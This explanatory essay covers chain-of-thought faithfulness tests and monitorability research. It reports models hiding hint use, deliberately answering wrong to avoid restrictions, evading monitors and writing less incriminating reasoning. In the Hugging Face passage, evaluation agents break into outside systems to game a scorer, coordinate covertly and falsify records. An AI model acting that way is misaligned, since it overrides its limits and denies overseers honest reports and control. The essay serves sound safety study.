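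A chain of thought gives reasons in ordinary language. Its advantage over a heat map is that the written steps can help produce the answer, because the model reads its own text as it continues. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears in the text, and the answer may come from there instead. Barez and colleagues describe work by Lindsey and colleagues on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly looked up what numbers of roughly that size add up to, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described a different method.

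Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did so.

### The hint test

Nobody can compare a chain of thought directly with a model's real reasons, so researchers give the model a known reason to choose an answer and check whether its chain of thought mentions that reason. Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach. According to Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team arranged the options in multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose B when it was wrong and wrote detailed arguments for it without mentioning the position. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

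Later versions mostly put the hint into words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used these steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, chosen at random.
3. If the model switches to that option, count the hint as having influenced it.
4. In those cases only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The score is

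faithfulness rate = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint / all influenced answers

Chen and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that compared Shapley values, tested two models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily faithful. When reinforcement learning led a model to exploit hints for reward, the model mentioned them in its reasoning less than 2% of the time.

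Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests three possible reasons for the increase: more explicit hints, a judge that accepted more kinds of acknowledgement, and changes to the model itself.

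The choice of judge matters a great deal. In one procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In a second, any chain with a telltale phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, passed, and three language models voted on the rest.

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
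|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data tags list this option as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. A model could write that the professor favours C and that it will work the problem out for itself, then reach C by a bad argument. This counts as an acknowledgement if mentioning the hint is enough, but not if the model must also state that it relied on the hint.

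### What the rate leaves out

In Young's study, twelve models answered 498 questions with each of the five hints in the table, giving 29,880 hinted answers. The model switched to the hinted option in 10,276 of these, and Sonnet found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of the switched answers. The overall rate is therefore 7,161 / 10,276, or 69.7%. In the other 3,115 cases, about one in ten of all hinted answers, the model switched without acknowledging the hint.

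The calculation excludes the 19,604 answers that did not switch, so it doesn't show how easily hints sway a model. Qwen3.5-27B has a much better rate than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but hints changed its answers about twice as often (44.6% of the time against 22.4%). Both models therefore switched to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint on roughly 14 of every 100 hinted questions.

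Some of the switches may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that is nearly undecided between two options may change its answer by chance. The test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful for leaving out a hint that had no effect.

The rate also describes the reasoning, which the user may not see. In a rougher keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as models suppressing what they recognise internally. That may be too strong, since a short answer to a multiple-choice question leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. Still, a refused borrower who receives only the final letter would not see the reasoning that the bank's developer can read.

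Finally, the test covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines standard questions without planted hints. One warning sign is when a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. Reasoning models generally did better than other models, but their reasoning was still not entirely faithful.

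### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model. They set three conditions for an explanation: the steps must be sound, the answer must depend on them, and they must include all the relevant causes. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the model's answer unchanged, the step fails the second condition. They also describe chains containing an error that the model corrects without writing the correction. For example, a chain might give the third side of a triangle as 16 cm, then add 13 cm to the other two sides. A reader who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's. Barez and colleagues would still use chains of thought for communication, but they want researchers to verify them, for instance by changing the input or the activations and observing the effect.

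Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, and any short account in words has to leave most of it out. On questions that take several steps of reasoning, they found that many of the chains that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more computation.

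The point about compression is right, but some omissions matter more than others. In the experiment with paired loan applications, the language model's remarks about debt may have described part of its computation. But whether we call the letter incomplete or unfaithful, the applicant did not learn from it that her religion had affected the result, which is the reason she would most want to contest.

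Someone watching for misconduct needs less from the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitoring as a new but fragile opportunity for AI safety, and criticises existing faithfulness tests for confusing whether a model tends to write its reasoning down with whether it has to. Copying a hinted letter is simple enough for a model to do without writing about it, but a long plan to sabotage a project may be too complicated to carry out without written reasoning. If so, the text could reveal the plan even though it leaves out a great deal. Monitoring could lose this advantage if developers adopt designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

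Some evidence suggests that models mention misconduct more readily than other influences. Sonnet's highest acknowledgement rate was for the hint about unauthorised access. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. That pattern is useful for monitoring, but it is bad for a user who wants to know how the model reached a correct answer. Even so, a monitor reading the chains in Young's study would have found no acknowledgement in about a fifth of the unauthorised-access cases.

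### Measuring monitorability

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a particular property of a model's behaviour, such as whether the model is cheating. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability depends on both the monitor and the model being monitored. For example, a perfectly faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

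Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, have a language model rate whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output. The models they tested did well on both. But a chain of thought can contain a complete argument for an answer that the model chose for another reason, so Emmons and colleagues present their ratings as a complement to tests with models that try to evade detection.

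OpenAI's approach checks the monitor against known facts about what the model did. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- **Intervention tests** change something in the input and ask whether the monitor can tell that this altered the model's behaviour. The hint test is one example. In another, the prompt states that the developer will not release the model if it shows advanced cybersecurity knowledge, and some models then reason about choosing a wrong answer on purpose.
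- **Process tests** use problems with only a few possible solutions. If a mathematics problem requires a particular theorem, the monitor should find signs of that theorem in the reasoning behind a correct answer.
- **Outcome-property tests** use results that reveal what the model did. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program passes the tests anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of this.

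Unlike Young's single comparison, the intervention tests account for answers that vary by chance. Guan and colleagues also tell the monitor that the hint was present in every run, even when it was absent, so the monitor can't succeed just by detecting which prompts contained a hint.

The basic score is

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model cheats in 50 of 1,000 coding runs. A monitor flags 40 of these and also flags 19 of the 950 honest runs. Its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.98, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.784. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25. One that never flags a run classifies 95% of the runs correctly but scores zero.

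The score does not depend on how often a model cheats, so it allows a fair comparison between models. For the same reason, a company can't use it to predict how many alarms will be false. If only one run in 10,000 involved cheating, then in a million runs the same monitor would catch 80 that involved cheating and wrongly flag about 20,000 honest ones.

Monitors given only the chain of thought did much better than those given only the actions and final answers. Longer chains were generally easier to monitor, so a developer could sometimes get similar performance and better monitorability by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, though this would take more compute. Asking the model afterwards whether it had used a hint or done anything suspicious also helped. This helped less when the monitor was given the model's reply without the new reasoning behind it, so a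 model's direct answers about its own conduct are a poor substitute for its chain of thought.

The results were weak on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to please the user. OpenAI also tested its own models with its own monitor, and it warns that the tests may be unrealistic or that models may recognise them. It has since released datasets and code so that others can run many of the tests, and has added results to the system cards of older models.

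### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

In December, OpenAI found no material loss of monitorability from reinforcement learning in two large training runs, but it did not rule out a loss at larger scales. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease as "substantial" and reports it at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning probably doesn't explain all of it.

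OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when instructed to. It stresses that its concerns rest largely on such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But if the flagging system relied on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from Astra writing down less evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

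### Reasoning as evidence after the Hugging Face breach

Investigators can also use written reasoning to find out why something went wrong. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let a researcher from Redwood Research and two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' raw chains of thought, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged without permission.

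METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, so they looked for a way to get a pass from the scorer anyway. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined in because they expected it to help the group's attempts to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

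Without the reasoning, the attack would probably look like an attempt to steal answers. But the agents could already work out the expected answers. They held back from using them because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents' actions make little sense without knowing about this mistaken belief. The motive also affects the remedy. Protecting the answers better would not have solved the agents' main problem, but removing the impossible tasks might have taken away their reason to attack.

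The messages support this account. The investigators traced them to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that before the attack most of the group's activity concerned ways to fool the evaluation. Other agents acted on the messages, which makes them harder to dismiss as stories invented afterwards, although they are not independent evidence because they come from the same models. The agents' actions also fit the account, as when one prominent coordinator seemed to stop pursuing Hugging Face after the attack revealed no connection to its own task. METR notes, however, that this coordinator's transcript ends soon afterwards and that it may have run out of budget.

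The evidence about deception is weaker than an agent's written admission that its actions are unethical, because it depends on what agents didn't write. In every case METR saw where an agent reasoned about falsifying its transcript, the stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. But an agent that never mentions deceiving people may just have left this out, as models often leave out the hint in the hint test.

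About 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious experiment, but they could not rule out better-hidden ones. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, perhaps because OpenAI tries not to train on them. The reasoning could therefore help expose false entries in the record of actions.

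The investigators were less confident than they would have been about a simpler incident. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), so the investigators left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR worries that this may have made the agents' motives look better than they were, and could not rule out that the model was deliberately deceptive.

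The investigators also had no access to the model behind the other 95% or so, so they could not test whether it still showed an interest in the scorer when given solvable tasks or told that nobody would check its transcript. Their account of its motive is therefore an experimentally untested interpretation of documents. Karvonen and colleagues found the same weakness in causal claims based on a model's activations.

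OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could redact any non-public information. It allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and they had to paraphrase others. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It also admits that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction.

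In a comment on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, a reader calls these terms extremely restrictive and asks for the kind of access and editorial independence that the US agency for transport accidents has, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR also wants investigators to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, which this investigation did not cover. Legal powers could give investigators the training records and access to the model, but they would help less with a model like Astra if its reasoning leaves out the incriminating parts.
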